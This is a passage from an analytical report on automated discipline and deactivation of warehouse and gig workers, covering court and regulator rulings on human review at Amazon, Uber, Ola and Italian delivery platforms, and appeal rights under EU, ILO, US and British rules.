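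Minnesota, New York, Oregon and Washington have similar laws, according to Fortune (2024). New York's law prohibits quotas that increase the risk of injury, WorkCompCentral noted when the governor signed it. Enforcement outside California has been modest. The Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry cited Amazon for failing to give workers a written quota, and Amazon contested the citations. Washington issued its first citations in 2025, against a Safeway distribution centre that tracked workers' breaks to the minute and often changed its quotas. The fines totalled just over $26,000, according to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Warehouse quota violations result in fines for Auburn distribution center* (2025).

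Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Fights States on Defining Quotas in Warehouse Safety Laws* describes a continuing dispute over what counts as a quota. A target that depends on how fast 75% of colleagues work fits these laws awkwardly because it changes. But an employer that can calculate the target to issue a warning can also tell the worker what it is.

### The harm an accurate warning can do

Gerald Bryson counted stock at Amazon's JFK8 warehouse in 2018. After warnings about mistakes, he slowed down to count more carefully, and on 6 December Amazon faulted him for counting 295 items an hour when it expected 478. He sped up to 371 and got further warnings, some for errors. In January 2019 he was fast and accurate enough to earn written praise, but by then his feet were swelling and his whole body ached. If all the warnings were correct, even an excellent reviewer would have approved them, and the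 review would not have reduced his pain.

Cavagnaro needed someone to correct his attendance record, but Bryson needed a lower target or more time. Most of the evidence on warehouse workers' health is about problems like Bryson's.

In 2020, Washington State put Amazon's fulfilment centres in a separate class for workplace injury insurance because their injury rate was markedly higher than that of other warehouse operators, according to WorkCompCentral. Amazon's premiums rose by 15%, while the other operators' premiums fell by 20%. In 2022, the state's safety regulators fined Amazon for requiring a pace of work that increased the risk of sprains, strains and similar injuries, NBC Philadelphia reported. Amazon said it would appeal.

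A 2021 study by the union-backed Strategic Organizing Center, covered by GeekWire, reported 5.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at Amazon's fulfilment centres. Unions were trying to organise those workers and had an interest in a high figure, but the state insurer's comparison also suggests a high injury rate. Neither comparison can separate the effect of discipline from that of the work itself. Amazon's warehouses also differ from others in their use of robots and share of new workers, either of which could affect injuries.

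There is less evidence on stress. Workers at JFK8 could not easily see their own time-off-task totals, and some recorded their whole shift in a notebook in case a manager asked. Paul Stroup, who led teams at Amazon that studied its warehouse workforce, told the New York Times about experiments in which prodding workers did not make them productive enough to justify the anxiety it caused. The result is more believable because Amazon funded the research and the finding was unwelcome, but it is hard to know how much weight to give it without the sample size or effect size.

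Before the pandemic, Amazon lost about 3% of its hourly workers every week, or roughly 150% a year, almost double the rate in retail and logistics generally. Monitoring is only one possible reason. Amazon also guaranteed pay rises only for a worker's first three years and offered workers thousands of dollars to resign, and some recruits had three-hour commutes.

### How many warnings were wrong

None of these records contains an error rate for automatic warnings. Calculating one would require an independent check of a random sample of warnings. Amazon probably had much of the material for such a check. Under its New York guidelines, HR was supposed to store the notes of each time-off-task interview with the supporting documents. But when the NLRB demanded a year of disciplinary notices in Bryson's case, Amazon told the judge that producing thousands of them would be unduly burdensome.

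Ofori Agboka, the head of HR for Amazon's warehouses, told the New York Times that "98 percent of everything's going great". He was talking about workers' experiences in general and probably did not mean it as a measurement. If 2% of the notices at JFK8 were wrong, that would be about 260 in one year.

The answer also depends on what counts as an error. Santos was away from her assigned task for a long time on the day Amazon dismissed her, so an auditor who only compared her total with the scanner log might have found no error, but one who asked why she was walking around would have found one. An employer that checked only the minutes could report a very low error rate while dismissing people for time they lost because it hadn't given them a place to work.

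## Court and regulator findings on review at gig platforms

While Amazon's lawyers had a reason to play down managers' part in discipline, lawyers for the ride-hailing company Uber had a reason to emphasize human review. Article 22 of the GDPR would not apply if people had really reviewed Uber's decisions to close drivers' accounts. Drivers challenged Uber's description of that review in Amsterdam, where the company has its European headquarters.

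### Two rulings on uncontested facts

Uber lost the earliest case by default because it did not appear in court. Six drivers had sued after Uber deactivated them for alleged fraud, and the Amsterdam District Court largely accepted their account because nobody disputed it. *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2021) reports that the court annulled the deactivations as solely automated decisions and gave Uber a week to reverse them. When the judgment became public in April 2021, *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* (ITV, 2021) reported that Uber said it had known nothing of the case and called the judgment "automatic and not considered". The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, replied that bailiffs had served the papers at Uber's headquarters. Nobody presented evidence about Uber's reviewers, so the judgment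 does not show how they worked.

Uber did defend a separate case, which the British App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) filed in October 2020. It concerned three drivers from the UK and one from Lisbon. Uber's systems had linked one driver to irregular trips, and Uber accused another of using software to manipulate its app.

On 11 March 2021, the same district court held that these deactivations were not solely automated. According to WageIndicator's summary of the ruling, *March 2021*, Uber explained that software only detected possible fraud, and that the company closed an account only if two employees on its risk team agreed. The law firm De Clercq adds that the team was said to follow internal protocols and use its own knowledge and experience. The court called this "meaningful human intervention".

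But the court had not tested Uber's description. Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) explain in *The Ola & Uber judgments* that Dutch civil courts treat a statement as proven if the other side does not contest it, and the drivers had not contested this one. The rule is awkward here because a driver in London cannot know what two employees in another country did with his file. The court also found that Uber had failed to tell two of the four drivers what fraud it accused them of, and ordered the company to give them the personal data behind its decision.

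### What Uber could not show on appeal

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* describes the procedure Uber defended, in which software called ERAF applied dozens of rules to detect fraud and two risk-team employees then made the final decision. Uber's protocols required the employees to examine facts beyond the software's signal before confirming or ruling out fraud.

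Uber said that its team in Kraków had investigated every case by hand. As described, that process meets much of what regulators ask of a reviewer. But the court wanted evidence that the investigations had happened, and Uber had not shown that they were "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*.

TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* quotes the court as saying that Uber had not made clear what qualifications or level of knowledge the reviewers had. Uber also had not explained how they influenced the decisions. The court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. It also had no examples or figures for drivers whose accounts the team had restored or closed based on a conversation with them after a temporary block.

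The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed them before closing the account. Uber had also told this driver, but not the other three, what behaviour had led to the deactivation. The court found it sufficiently plausible that a person had really intervened.

An interview is good evidence that a review took place, because the worker was there and can contradict a false account of it. The worker can also supply facts that the software lacks, such as the spill that explained 12 of Marta's idle minutes. An interview is still a modest requirement, and the interviewer can ignore every answer.

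Uber told the news site TechCrunch that it was disappointed the court had not recognised its "robust processes". It still maintained that people had made the decisions, and said the rulings concerned only a few drivers deactivated between 2018 and 2020.

### Proving a review from records

An employer that relies on human review must be able to prove that the review took place, and a written procedure will not be enough if the worker disputes that anyone followed it. The court did not prescribe a form of proof, but the gaps it found suggest that an employer should record who reviewed each case, what they examined besides the software's signal, what the worker said and the reasons for the decision. The employer should also keep proof of the reviewers' training and count how many signals they dismiss.

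A platform's software might send its risk team 1,000 fraud signals in a year. If the platform can show that the team dismissed 180 of them, 60 after talking to the driver, it has strong evidence that its reviewers could change the outcome. If it can produce only 1,000 entries marked "confirmed", a court has little reason to believe that the reviewers did more than click a button, even if every driver was cheating. The platform would then have to use notes on individual files to prove that the team reviewed the cases.

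Joseph Gomez, the Amazon coordinator who dismissed Daequan Smith, might well have passed this test. He could describe his checks under oath, although he had not checked the clock entries. A court that asks whether a review was real can therefore accept one that missed the crucial fact.

### The order to explain, and the penalty

The appeal court also ordered Uber to explain the automated decisions to the three drivers. According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on the appeal rulings, such an explanation must give the factors in the decision and their relative weight at an aggregate level, in enough detail for the driver to understand the reasons. Uber objected that this would reveal trade secrets and help people evade its fraud checks. The court held that withholding everything was disproportionate, since Uber could disclose part of the information. In February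 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled similarly in case C-203/22 that a company invoking trade secrets must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

The Amsterdam appeal court limited the right to an explanation of the software to solely automated decisions, so the driver whom Uber had interviewed was not entitled to one. Metikoš criticises this reading because software can be crucial to a decision that a person formally makes. Austria's data protection authority had read the same provision more broadly in 2020. Under the Amsterdam court's reading, a platform that introduces real review also no longer has to explain its software's logic, even though the software still selects which drivers the reviewers investigate.

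Uber responded to the order by sending more information about its human reviewers. According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, it gave nothing meaningful about the profiling or the factors in the automated part of the decision. On 5 October 2023, the district court held that Uber had not complied in the case of two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal, and owed them €584,000. The sum covered 146 days at €4,000 a day, and it kept growing. Uber again argued that the decisions were not automated, but the judge refused to reopen that question or cap the penalty.

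The union supported the drivers and had an interest in presenting the ruling as a triumph, but *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), from the EU agency Eurofound, gives the same sum. The court considered Uber's explanation sufficient for a third driver, according to Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* (2023). That driver was presumably one of the three whom Uber had not interviewed, since the order to explain covered only them. Uber could therefore explain at least one deactivation, apparently without revealing its fraud checks.

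### An €825 million fine for suspensions nobody reviewed

The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 for automated deactivations between 2018 and 2022 and for failing to inform drivers about them properly. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. A French human rights organisation took the complaints to the CNIL, and the Dutch authority handled the case because of the location of Uber's headquarters.

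CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the authority found no human involvement in temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, or in temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. Uber denies that it ever automated a permanent deactivation. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports Uber's argument that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that a person reviewed these accounts before closing them permanently. Uber has appealed, and the authority says the violations have stopped.

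The authority's finding differs from the appeal court's. The authority objected to decisions in which it found no reviewer at all, so it did not have to judge the quality of any review. The court doubted that Uber's risk team had really reviewed three permanent deactivations for fraud. The published summaries of the fine do not mention decisions of that kind.

Software alone had suspended the driver and cut off their income, so careful review before the later permanent deactivation would not have made the suspension lawful. The Platform Work Directive's rule on suspensions closes this gap in human review.

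The size of the fine is a poor guide to how many people Uber wronged, because regulators set GDPR fines partly by turnover. PPC Land calculates that this one was about 1.85% of Uber's turnover in 2025. The authority has not published the number of drivers affected. Uber says the fine is disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. But that figure excludes suspensions for suspected fraud, which may have affected many more drivers.

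PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that helped the French drivers, is preparing a class action for compensation. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* describes a case that a different foundation has already brought over Uber's automated pay and ride allocation. That case does not concern deactivation, and the court has yet to rule.

### Ola's automatic deductions

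Drivers also sued Ola, another ride-hailing company, to find out how its software treated them. In March 2021, the Amsterdam District Court found that Article 22 covered one type of decision, in which Ola's system automatically penalized drivers financially for rides it classed as invalid. The court held that these penalties and deductions affected drivers significantly because they changed drivers' rights under their agreement with Ola. Ola had to tell drivers the main criteria for these decisions and the role each played, so that drivers could check whether the decisions were correct.

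Gellert and colleagues believe the Ola ruling was the first by a court in Europe to recognise a GDPR right to an explanation of an automated decision. They infer that Ola probably needed a way for drivers to ask for human intervention. Reviews could be expensive for a company that makes thousands of small deductions, although only drivers who objected would need one.

The court held that the drivers had not proved that Ola's other systems, which profiled earnings, detected irregularities and allocated rides, affected them significantly. In April 2023, the appeal court ordered Ola to explain how it used earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores" in automated decisions about work and fares. Even if a score never leads to an account being closed, it can reduce a driver's income because good rides go to other drivers, and there may be no point at which a reviewer would normally see the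 case.

### Italian riders who could not reach a reviewer

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, investigated two food delivery companies whose software mainly controlled riders' access to work. In June 2021, it fined Foodinho, which runs Glovo in Italy, €2.6 million. Foodinho scored about 19,000 riders on factors including customer and restaurant ratings and work at busy times. Riders with high scores could book shifts first, so those with low scores lost work even if their accounts stayed open.

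The Garante found that Foodinho had no procedure for riders to obtain human intervention, give their view or contest decisions, including decisions that excluded some of them from work. It also found that the company had not ensured that its scores were accurate. It required Foodinho to create these safeguards, check its data and results for errors, and prevent discriminatory use of customers' ratings.

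In July 2021, the Garante fined Deliveroo's Italian company €2.5 million over similar failings that affected about 8,000 riders. Deliveroo's software assigned orders and, until November 2020, also gave priority in booking shifts to riders who reliably turned up for the shifts they booked and often worked on busy weekend evenings. The Garante again ordered the company to give riders access to a person and to check regularly that its algorithms produced correct results.

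In December 2020, a court in Bologna ruled on Deliveroo's shift-booking system in a discrimination case brought by unions. Deliveroo lowered the ranking of riders who missed a shift or cancelled late, generally regardless of their reason. The court held that this discriminated against riders who were on strike, among others. It noted that Deliveroo made exceptions for certain accidents and for faults in its own app. The company could therefore take reasons into account when it chose to. Human reviewers who applied the general rule correctly would have repeated the discrimination, as Amazon's HR staff did when they refused to restore strikers' hours.

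The Garante fined Foodinho again in November 2024, this time €5 million, for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 riders. It opened the investigation after a 26-year-old rider died in a road accident in Florence while making a delivery. The company then sent him a standard message saying it had deactivated his account for breaking its terms. Anyone who knew about the accident would presumably have stopped the message. The Garante again found that riders had no proper way to obtain human intervention or contest automated decisions, more than three years after it first ordered Foodinho to provide one.

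### Failed face checks

Platforms ask workers for selfies and compare them with a stored photo to prevent account sharing. The Garante's 2024 decision banned Foodinho from continuing to use facial recognition for this purpose. It imposed the ban because Foodinho lacked a proper legal basis for processing biometric data, so even thorough human review of failed checks would not have prevented it.

In the best-known dispute over a failed identity check, Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier for Uber Eats in England, lost access to his account in 2021 after Uber told him of "continued mismatches" between his selfies and his profile photo. He claimed indirect race discrimination, with support from the ADCU and Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission. A tribunal refused to dismiss the claim early, and Uber settled in March 2024 for an undisclosed sum. Uber said that its checks included "robust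 human review" and that automated facial verification was not why he had temporarily lost access. Because the case settled before a full hearing, the tribunal did not rule on the merits and Uber did not have to prove either statement.

Repeated mismatches can look like stronger evidence than they are. Suppose a system wrongly rejects 1% of genuine selfies on average. If its errors were independent, a genuine courier would fail two checks in a row once in 10,000 pairs. But if the system recognises one courier's face badly and rejects 30% of his selfies, he will fail both checks in 9% of pairs. A reviewer who sees only the number of failures will be most suspicious of the people for whom the software works worst. Reviewers can often settle the question in a minute by comparing the selfie with the reference photograph, and a video call would settle most of the remaining cases.

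### What each body accepted as proof

| Decision | Evidence on human review | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam District Court, Uber, 2021 (contested case) | Uber's own description, which the drivers had not disputed | Review accepted |
| Amsterdam Court of Appeal, Uber, 2023: three drivers | A described procedure, with nothing to show how it worked in their cases | Review rejected; order to explain |
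| Amsterdam Court of Appeal, Uber, 2023: fourth driver | An interview before deactivation | Review accepted |
| Dutch data protection authority, Uber, 2026 | No human involvement found in the decisions at issue | €825 million fine, under appeal |
| Garante, Foodinho and Deliveroo, 2021 | No adequate procedure for riders to reach a person | Fines of €2.6 million and €2.5 million |
| Uber Eats face checks, 2024 | Uber's statement, which no tribunal tested at a full hearing | Settlement |

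The two Amsterdam courts heard much the same account of the same team but differed over how much of it Uber had to substantiate. The appeal court's approach is better suited to these disputes, because the platform holds all the records. The Garante was mainly concerned with whether riders could reach a reviewer at all, a requirement that a channel could formally satisfy even if it answered every complaint with a standard refusal. But the Garante also came closest to asking whether the decisions were right, because it required checks on the accuracy of the results.

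None of these bodies required an independent estimate of how often reviewers err. The Amsterdam courts were applying data protection law and did not have to establish whether the drivers had committed fraud, so their rulings do not settle whether the three who won on appeal were innocent or whether the fourth was guilty.

### Which cases reach a court

*Data Subject Rights as a Tool for Platform Worker Resistance*, a study of the Amsterdam cases, describes them as strategic litigation, which organisations bring partly to change the law or expose a practice. These organisations have good reason to choose cases with sympathetic workers and weak company procedures. The contested deactivation case involved four drivers and the default judgment involved six, so the results cannot show how Uber's risk team treated other drivers.

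Companies also influence which cases reach a ruling, because they can settle those they expect to lose or restore an account before anyone sues. Many workers never complain. In a survey the Dutch authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention when an automated system makes a decision about them, PPC Land reported.

The 171 French complaints cover more people, but they came from drivers unhappy enough to contact a human rights organisation. Uber's records would be more informative. If Uber had told the appeal court how many drivers its team had cleared after a fraud signal, outsiders would have learned how often its reviewers overruled the software, though not whether they were right to.

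## Appeal rights and what happens when workers use them

Most workers who object to an automated decision appeal to the company that made it and never reach a court. Stephen Normandin, the driver Amazon dismissed for falling efficiency, appealed to Amazon. According to the UK Labour Law Blog, he never spoke to anyone and instead received a series of emails, each signed with a different name. In the last one, Amazon told him it had already taken his difficulties into account.

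Normandin could not tell whether somebody had looked at his case again. An appeal has a fair chance of correcting a mistake if the worker gets:

- notice of the decision, through a channel the worker actually uses (Daequan Smith's 48-hour warning went to an email account he checked once or twice a week)
- reasons specific enough to answer, such as "no scans between 10:20 and 10:32" instead of "low efficiency"
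- access to the data behind the decision
- a reviewer who did not make the first decision and has no mistake of their own to defend
- a deadline for the answer
- income while waiting
- a remedy that covers the loss as well as restoring the job or account

Workers on very low incomes probably have few savings and may have to give up on an appeal long before a careful reviewer gets to the file. Human Rights Watch cites a March 2026 survey of more than 1,000 food delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux, who worked 63 hours a week on average and earned less than €4 an hour after expenses, or about €250 a week at most.

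### Two weeks for an answer under the platform directive

Article 11 of the Platform Work Directive, which EUR-Lex publishes in full, entitles gig workers to an oral or written explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported. The platform must also name a contact person with whom the worker can discuss the facts and reasons. For the most serious decisions, including suspensions, account closures and refusals to pay, it must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. (California's SB 947 also requires a written notice, but gives employees no right to appeal.)

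The worker or a representative can then ask for a review. The platform has two weeks to send a written reply that is "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated". The last email to Normandin would probably not have met that standard. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay adequate compensation. It must also take steps to prevent such decisions, if appropriate by changing the system or switching it off.

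The two time limits in Article 11 conflict. Suppose a platform closes a courier's account on 1 March, and she asks for a review on 12 March. The platform must reply by 26 March. But it must also correct an unlawful decision within two weeks "of the adoption of the decision". In *The Platform Work Directive*, a guide for the European Trade Union Confederation, Wray (2026) takes this to mean the original decision. The correction would then be due by 15 March, eleven days before the reply. The earlier deadline could help the courier if she later claims compensation for the delay, but a platform that only discovers its mistake during the review cannot meet it.

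Workers can challenge more than formal decisions. Wray notes that under the directive's preamble, a "decision" includes a set of decisions or the absence of a decision. A driver who stops receiving offers of work could therefore ask for a review even if their account is still open. This right is hard to use in practice because the platform may never tell the driver that it has stopped sending offers, and the driver may assume that demand is low that week.

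Article 11, titled "Human review", does not require the reviewer to be someone other than the person who made the first decision. The contact person must have the authority to discuss and clarify the decision, but need not have the power to reverse it. The article does not require the platform to pay the worker during the two weeks. The duty to correct applies only to decisions that infringe the worker's rights. If a contract lets the platform close an account for any lawful reason, the platform might argue that closing it over a factual mistake about late deliveries infringed no right.

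Other articles help a worker who takes the dispute further. Governments must provide access to impartial dispute resolution, and courts must be able to order platforms to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential information. A platform may not punish a worker for complaining. If it dismisses someone who then produces facts suggesting retaliation, the platform generally has to prove it had another reason.

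Article 11 excludes workers who count as "business users" under a separate EU regulation on online marketplaces, which could include self-employed tradespeople who find private customers through a platform. Couriers who work for a subcontractor do have the right to a review, but Wray notes that the platform, which runs the software and would have to conduct the review, has no contract with them. National laws will have to settle how the two companies share that duty, and most member states have not yet adopted theirs.

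### A global treaty that is not yet in force

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is the UN agency in which governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards. On 12 June 2026 its conference adopted Convention 193, the first global treaty on gig work, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions, as Human Rights Watch (2026) reported. Delegates vote individually, and each country sends two from its government, one from its employers and one from its workers. According to the National Law Review's *ILO Adopts First Global Labor Standard for Platform Work* (2026), the US and New Zealand governments voted against the convention, and the UK and Indian governments abstained.

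Article 15 of the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) lets workers request a written explanation of significant automated decisions that harm their working arrangements or access to work. They can also request a review, "as appropriate", of decisions that withhold pay, suspend or deactivate an account, or end the working relationship. Governments must ensure "appropriate human involvement" in both the explanation and the review.

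The convention's rule is weaker than the European one. It requires an answer "without unreasonable delay" but sets no deadline, and a platform owes an explanation only to workers who ask. It covers only decisions "generated by" an automated system, whereas the directive also includes decisions that a system supported. A platform whose employees approve each deactivation with a click could argue that a person generated the decision. Uber made a similar argument in Amsterdam.

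De Stefano (2026), in *Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026*, argues that a "review" must mean meaningful human review, because running the same data through the same logic again does not really review the decision. On this reading, a person has to examine the facts, consider the worker's explanation and be able to reverse the outcome. De Stefano also reads the ban on unlawful suspensions broadly, as covering suspensions that are groundless or manifestly unreasonable and cases where a platform leaves an account open but stops supplying work. De Stefano had earlier drafted a more detailed proposal at the request of the International Trade Union Confederation.

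The first argument is persuasive, since running the same program again would normally produce the same answer. But the negotiators chose the word "appropriate" twice, and Littler's *ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers*, from a law firm that represents employers, reports that they contested these provisions very heavily. One objection was that the ILO should regulate labour and not technology. A government that wants only a minimal appeal process will find room for one in the text. Human Rights Watch reported that negotiators also ran out of time to finish a non-binding recommendation with more detailed guidance. (The National Law Review describes the convention as having such a recommendation, which is probably a mistake.)

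The convention binds only countries that ratify it and comes into force twelve months after the ILO registers two ratifications. Two ratifications registered in December 2026 would bring it into force in December 2027. In September, Mauritius's government favoured ratification but was still checking whether its laws were compatible, according to allAfrica's *Ile Maurice*. Unions from eight Latin American countries were still campaigning for ratification in October, according to iProfesional's *Trabajadores de Uber y Rappi lanzan plan de lucha regional*.

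The treaty has already had some influence in Brazil. O Dia's *Entregadores de aplicativo* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court took cases about Uber and the delivery company Rappi off its agenda so that the parties could comment on the treaty. Brazil has not ratified it, and ratification would need the approval of Congress and the president.

Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* argues that the convention should serve as a benchmark beyond gig work, because a warehouse worker can know as little about an automated decision as a courier does. It cites as a precedent the ILO's 2011 convention on domestic workers, which anticipated later standards for workers generally. However, it concedes that conventional workplaces may already have other ways to appeal.

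### An explanation without an appeal in the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers people in conventional jobs as well as job applicants, who have few other appeal rights. As Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* sets out, a person can demand an explanation of a decision an employer made "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The employer must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

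The duty to explain a decision under Article 86 applies even if the software was not its sole basis, so an employer cannot avoid the duty by adding a human reviewer. But the article does not give anyone a right to have the decision reconsidered. An applicant might learn that the software marked her down for a gap in her employment and that the recruiter relied on the score. To get more than this explanation, she would have to rely on another law, such as a ban on discrimination if she was on maternity leave during the gap.

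The start date of this right is uncertain. *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the original date of 2 August 2026. The omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk personnel systems to December 2027, but the European Commission's *Article 86* places the article in a different chapter, on monitoring and remedies. A rejected applicant could argue that the right already applies. An employer could reply that no hiring system legally counts as high-risk until the postponed rules take effect.

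### Seattle's notice period and Washington's panel

Seattle's deactivation ordinance, which took effect in January 2025, covers food couriers and many other app-based workers. A platform must have a reasonable written policy and, before most deactivations, give the worker 14 days' notice and the records it relied on. It can deactivate a worker immediately for egregious misconduct, such as assault. If the worker challenges the decision, the platform has 14 days to respond, and someone with the authority to reinstate the worker must certify the response.

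The notice period lets couriers keep earning while they appeal. A courier who objects on the first day could have an answer by the day the account is due to close. The ordinance does less to make the review independent, because the person who certifies the response works for the platform. Until June 2027, the city's labour office can enforce procedural duties such as notice, but it cannot decide whether a particular deactivation was justified. Uber and the grocery delivery company Instacart argued in court that the ordinance violated their freedom of speech, but in 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block it.

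A 2022 Washington State law gives ride-hailing drivers a separate process for appealing deactivation. A driver resource centre, funded by a small charge on each trip, can represent them throughout. The company has 30 days from the driver's request to explain the deactivation and provide the information it relied on. If the driver disputes the explanation, the two sides have another 30 days to settle the matter informally.

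Unresolved cases go to a panel that includes a neutral third party whom both sides accept. The panel asks whether the company had just cause, and it can make binding decisions and award back pay. This process comes closer to meeting the seven requirements than the other rules for gig workers described so far, but it is slow. A driver who would have cleared $700 a week loses $6,000 in the 60 days before the panel stage, and back pay awarded months later comes too late to cover rent due in the meantime.

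### How ordinary dismissal law reaches automated decisions

Many countries require employers to have a fair reason for dismissing an employee and to follow a fair procedure, whether or not they use software. Most private employers in the US have no such general duty, so an employee there usually needs a contract or a specific law to challenge a dismissal. Owen, for example, was protected by the family leave law.

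A 2021 analysis on the UK Labour Law Blog argues that under British law a fully automated dismissal could hardly ever be fair. The employer has to show a tribunal its principal reason for the dismissal, which may be difficult if a score combines speed, refused tasks and customer ratings in a way the employer does not understand. It also needs reasonable grounds for believing the employee performed badly or broke the rules. The analysis argues that software output can only start the necessary investigation, and that a person has to look for explanations outside the data, such as the hour that Lira, an Amazon Flex driver, sometimes spent queuing at the depot before she could begin her deliveries.

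Under the official code of practice, the employer should also give the employee enough information to answer the allegation, hold a meeting and offer an appeal to someone impartial, such as a different manager. Software can send the letters and schedule the meeting, but it would have trouble with the rest.

If Marta worked in Britain, these rules would help her most when her employer dismissed her in October. But the spill happened in March, and tribunals generally do not reopen an earlier warning unless the employer gave it in bad faith or it was plainly inappropriate. She would do better to appeal against the warning while the supervisor still remembers asking her to clean up.

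A tribunal also judges only whether Marta's dismissal was within the range of responses open to a reasonable employer, not whether she was really idle. A manager who investigated each gap properly and honestly disbelieved her could be wrong and still dismiss her fairly in law. Even if she won, she would probably receive money, because British tribunals rarely order reinstatement.

Few gig workers can use these rules, since only employees can claim unfair dismissal. In 2021 most employees also needed two years' service. That period falls to six months in January 2027, but the restriction to employees remains. Workers whose jobs depend most on software are therefore the least likely to have a claim. Australia has created a separate claim for unfair deactivation. Since February 2025, gig workers with at least six months of regular work have been able to take certain cases to the national employment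 tribunal, which can order a platform to restore the worker's account and lost pay.

### Houston's unverifiable scores

An appeal cannot correct a score that nobody can check. Houston's public school district rated teachers with EVAAS, software from the company SAS that estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and used low scores as a ground for ending contracts. SAS kept the code secret, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores from the information available. The district did not verify them either.

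In May 2017, a federal magistrate judge allowed the teachers' claim of unfair procedure to go to trial. Under the US Constitution, a public employer may not take away a protected job without due process, and the judge held that the teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were right. Someone could have lost a job because of a mistake in the data or the code without anyone noticing. The judge did not order SAS to publish its code, reasoning that a public employer that cannot reconcile a secret algorithm with a fair procedure should drop the policy and let the vendor keep the algorithm secret.

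The district had also told teachers that it could not correct one score without rerunning the analysis for everyone, which was expensive and could have changed other teachers' scores. The same difficulty can arise wherever software ranks workers against each other. If a warehouse removes one faulty record from the calculation of its bottom 5%, another worker may fall into that group.

The court rejected the teachers' argument that the scores were too unreliable for the district to use at all. The constitutional rule it applied does not bind private companies. The case never reached trial because the district settled in October 2017 and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on such scores as long as the scores remained unverifiable.

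| Rule | Reasons and data | Reviewer | Time limit | Income and remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | Written reasons by the day a serious decision takes effect | The platform, possibly the same person | Reply within two weeks | Correction, or compensation if that is impossible; no interim pay |
| ILO Convention 193 | Written explanation on request | "Appropriate human involvement" | No "unreasonable delay" | "Appropriate and effective remedies" |
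| AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation on request | None | None | None |
| Seattle ordinance | Reasons and the records relied on | Someone at the platform who can reinstate | 14 days | Work usually continues during 14 days' notice |
| Washington State law | Explanation and information on request | Panel with a neutral member | 30 days to explain, 30 to settle, then the panel | Reinstatement and back pay |
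| British unfair dismissal law | Enough to answer the allegation | Another manager, then a tribunal | No fixed limit for the employer | Usually compensation |

### What the outcome figures show

Platforms publish little about how appeals end, and the new European rules may do little to change that. The directive requires platforms to give authorities and workers' representatives the number of people who work through them, their average hours and income, and their terms and conditions. The list does not include how many accounts a platform closed, how many workers appealed or how many got their accounts back. Authorities could ask for the evaluations done every two years, but the directive does not require those to include any specific figures.

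Human Rights Watch surveyed 127 gig workers in Texas for *The Gig Trap* (2025), its investigation of seven US platforms. Nearly half of those who had been deactivated were later cleared of wrongdoing. That is at most about 60 people, and the sample could not be random because nobody outside the platforms has a complete list of their workers. The survey probably also missed many people who had permanently lost their accounts and moved on to other work, which would make reinstatement look more common than it is.

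*Fired by an App* (2023), by the legal charity Asian Law Caucus and the campaign group Rideshare Drivers United, surveyed 810 Uber and Lyft drivers in California. Two-thirds had been deactivated temporarily or permanently, and about three in ten of those said they had received no explanation. Drivers with a grievance are more likely to join a group like Rideshare Drivers United and answer its questions, so the two-thirds figure is probably too high for drivers in general. The lack of explanations is more informative about appeals, because drivers can hardly contest an accusation they do not know.

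### Why half of appeals can succeed when most decisions are right

Suppose a platform deactivates 1,000 workers, 150 of them wrongly. Wronged workers are more likely to appeal, so 60 of the 150 do, compared with 60 of the other 850. If the reviewers judge every case correctly, they reverse 60 of the 120 decisions, a reversal rate of 50%, even though only 15% of all the deactivations were wrong.

An outsider who knew only the number of deactivations, appeals and reversals could not work out the 15%. If the reviewers are reliable, at least 60 of the 1,000 decisions were wrong. Any number of the 880 people who did not appeal could also have been wrongly deactivated, so the true error rate could be anything from 6% to 94%.

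A second platform also deactivates 1,000 workers, but 400 of them wrongly. Its notices are vague and its replies come from a template, so only 20 people appeal, ten of whom were wrongly deactivated. A hurried reviewer reinstates two of those ten and rejects the other 18 appeals. This platform can advertise that it upheld 90% of the decisions that workers appealed, although it wrongly deactivated more than twice as many people as the first platform and corrected two mistakes instead of 60.

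Improving the appeal process can make the figures look worse. If the second platform sent clear reasons and hired better reviewers, both its appeals and its reversals would rise, even if its software made the same mistakes as before. A regulator who treated a high reversal rate as a sign of bad decisions would discourage platforms from improving their appeal process.

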